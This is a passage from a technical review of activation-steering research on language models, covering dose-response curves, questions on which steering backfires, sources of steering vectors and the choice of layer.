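| Average | | | 9.6% | 21.3% | 82.7% |

A program scored each reply by looking for "Choice: A" or "Choice: B", and counted replies without a readable choice against steering. This is stricter than comparing two logits because the model has to write the answer. The control also carried over between kinds of scenario. Vectors built from first-person decisions gave a swing of 80 points on new first-person scenarios and 67 points on scenarios where the model was carrying out a task.

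The average rise of 61 points is about five times Raj's average effect. Larger doses may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues added vectors 1.4 to 4.1 times as long as the average difference between the paired rationales, while Raj never went above twice the average contrast. Liu and colleagues also checked for repetition on the same sample they used for the final scores, so their choice of layer and dose was not fully separate from the test, but lucky selection is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

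The fixed order of the options is a more serious weakness. In the scenario template, option A is always one way of acting and option B the other, so a vector that only made the model favour the letter A would count as controlling behaviour. This is less likely because the vectors came from text without lettered options, but swapping the letters would be a better test.

In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the vector for one behaviour also changed choices meant to test another. The swing averaged 78 points with the tested behaviour's own vector, 43 with a different behaviour's vector, and 9 with random vectors, even though the different behaviour's vector was almost at right angles to the right one. The model's written reasons partly explain this, because they reveal differences that a count of choices misses. When asked what to do with scattered recipes, the model left them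 scattered under both the vector against organisation and the vector for sensation seeking. Its reason was that collecting them seemed like too much structure in the first case, and that hunting for them was exciting in the second.

These results are strong on variation between inputs but weaker on the other tests. The quality checks cover unreadable choices and repetition, so they couldn't detect a loss like the 10-point drop in maths that Raj measured.

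### Questions on which steering backfires

Steering can help on average and still do harm on many questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that steering worked well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and that changes to the prompt could weaken it. Even for behaviours that steered well on average, it moved the answers to some questions away from the intended behaviour.

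In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict these failures. The study tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, always steering with a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 of 32 (relative depth 0.42). Braun measured reliability by the share of questions on which steering lowered the intended answer's logit relative to the other answer's.

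One predictor of reliable control is how closely the differences between training pairs point in the same direction. Each pair gives a difference between two states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose three pairs for one behaviour give (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1), and three for another give (2, 3), (2, 0) and (2, −3). Both sets average to (2, 0), so the steering vectors are identical. But the mean cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector is 0.93 for the first behaviour and 0.70 for the second. Braun found that behaviours with more closely aligned differences had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

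The other predictor is how far apart the two groups of states lie along the steering vector:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 when both are 2. A high d′ means the groups overlap little, and it was correlated with more reliable steering.

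Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that some question sets mix several behaviours or contain unclear examples, which would also scatter the differences. The measures are useful in either case because a developer can compute them from the training pairs, without generating steered text, and drop a behaviour that looks unpromising.

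However, they rank behaviours at one layer, and Braun didn't test whether they also rank layers. They may not, because in the emotion experiments on Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe could still separate emotions well at the last layer, where steering had almost no effect.

More data doesn't remove the problem. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. Vectors for the behaviours that steered best converged fastest as pairs were added, as we would expect if their examples give similar directions.

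### The shape of the dose curve

Under the rule from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, each unit of dose adds the same amount to the log-odds between two concepts. The probability of the favoured concept is then:

p(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + kα)))

Here b is the log-odds without steering, which depends on the prompt, and k is the effect of one unit of dose. With b = −3 and k = 1, the probability rises as follows:

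| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The first unit of dose raises the probability by 7 percentage points and the third raises it by 23, although both shift the log-odds equally. A behaviour can therefore seem unresponsive to steering at low doses and then switch over a narrow range, much as the code fence in Gemma 2-2B-it did.

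Because b differs between prompts, an average over prompts can hide how well steering works on each one. If b is −1 for one prompt and −5 for another, a dose of 3 gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, which average to 50%. Someone who saw only the average might think that steering had half worked on both prompts.

The rule leaves out two effects seen in practice. With one fixed k, it moves every prompt in the same direction, but steering backfires on some questions. It also has no term for damage, so it can't explain why Raj's hallucination scores rose under both positive and negative doses. Liu and colleagues had the same problem in their layer search. Some early layers showed a wide swing only because the model's replies had collapsed on one side, so they limited unreadable replies before comparing layers.

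The usable range starts where the edit changes the model's behaviour on enough prompts and ends where it harms the text or the model's other abilities. Raj's limit gives the upper end directly, but only for the abilities the benchmarks measure.

### Where the vector comes from

The examples used to build a steering vector, and the tokens at which the experimenter records activations, can matter as much as the steering strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compares these choices on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 20 goals that include mentioning cats, using many emojis and giving nonsensical answers. An edit counted as a success if the reply showed the behaviour and remained readable.

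The source text was an instruction and question without an answer, the same text with an answer that showed the behaviour, or the answer alone. The experimenters recorded either the last token or the average over all tokens:

| Source text | Success, last token | Success, average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

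The best source for a steering vector contains no example of the behaviour. According to the paper, this is because the last token before an answer carries the model's preparation for what it will write, while tokens in a finished answer mostly record what it has written. To test this, the experimenters took vectors from prompts with answers and removed the component along the preparation direction. Success fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the model.

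The experimenters then made the preparation signal cleaner. One prompt instructs the model to talk about dogs, gives examples, and ends partway through a reply: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The model's state at the last word reflects both the instruction and the half-finished sentence. So they ran the last question and the unfinished reply again without the instruction and examples, and subtracted the second state from the first. Subtracting this state instead of states from neutral examples raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen.

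These figures are the best results from a search over four depths and many doses, so they measure how well each source can do rather than how reliable one preset layer is. When the experimenters chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, reading the last token of the instruction and question still beat averaging over answers by 20 to 29 points.

Liu and colleagues also found that the model's finished responses were a poor source of steering vectors, because those vectors often produced the intended choice for the wrong reason. In the grocery scenario, the vector from rationales made the model leave the bags alone, citing a preference for flexibility, while the vector from responses made it say that it wasn't in the mood to unpack.

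Braun, by contrast, found that the source of a vector made little difference. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, recording some before the answer and some at the answer itself. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others. The studies may disagree because they scored steering differently. Braun compared the logits of two listed answers, which an imprecise vector may be enough to shift, while the other two studies looked at what the model wrote. If that explains the disagreement, the source of a vector matters most in free text, where control is also least reliable.

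### What these tests can show about late layers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns layers in the first 70% of the network. Raj's search and that of Liu and colleagues both included late layers but selected none of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average swing for five behaviours was 82 to 89 points at layers 8 to 12 (relative depth 0.26 to 0.39) and under 30 points after layer 14 (0.45). But Liu and colleagues used the same range of raw strengths at every layer, so later edits were weaker relative to the residual stream wherever its norm was larger. Raj's search partly avoids this problem because it scaled each vector to the typical contrast at its layer.

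The two searches also selected different layers for the same models. For Llama 3.1 8B, Raj selected layers 12 to 16, while Liu and colleagues selected layer 8. For Qwen2.5 7B, Raj selected layers 17 to 19, while Liu and colleagues selected layer 11. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues also steered the model during the prompt, where a change at an early layer can alter how the model interprets the situation. Raj began steering where the answer starts. A layer that works reliably with one procedure may therefore be a poor choice with another.

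At the last layer, the way a test assigns answer letters can determine the result. In Raj's questions, the sycophantic answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, but a fixed last-layer vector pushes towards the same letter every time. It would help on some questions and hurt on the others, with little average effect, however well the model represented sycophancy. In the scenarios by Liu and colleagues, the letters have fixed roles, so a last-layer vector that favoured A over B could score very well without affecting the behaviour at all.

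When the wanted token is the same every time, a last-layer edit can never make the model switch from that token to its rival. The edit changes the size of the stream, which multiplies the wanted token's lead by a positive number, and it also adds a push towards the wanted token. It can still fail to overcome a large deficit. Edits at earlier layers are less reliable. At a middle layer, for example, the remaining layers can turn the same vector into a push in either direction, so steering can backfire on individual questions.

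Multiple-choice benchmarks are also a weak check on the side effects of a last-layer edit. If a vector shifts the logits of A, B, C and D equally, their order stays the same at any steering strength, so scores on tests such as MMLU don't change. The same vector could fill every free-form answer with one repeated word. HellaSwag might reveal some of the damage because it compares the probabilities of whole endings, but a developer steering near the output would still need to test long free-form answers.
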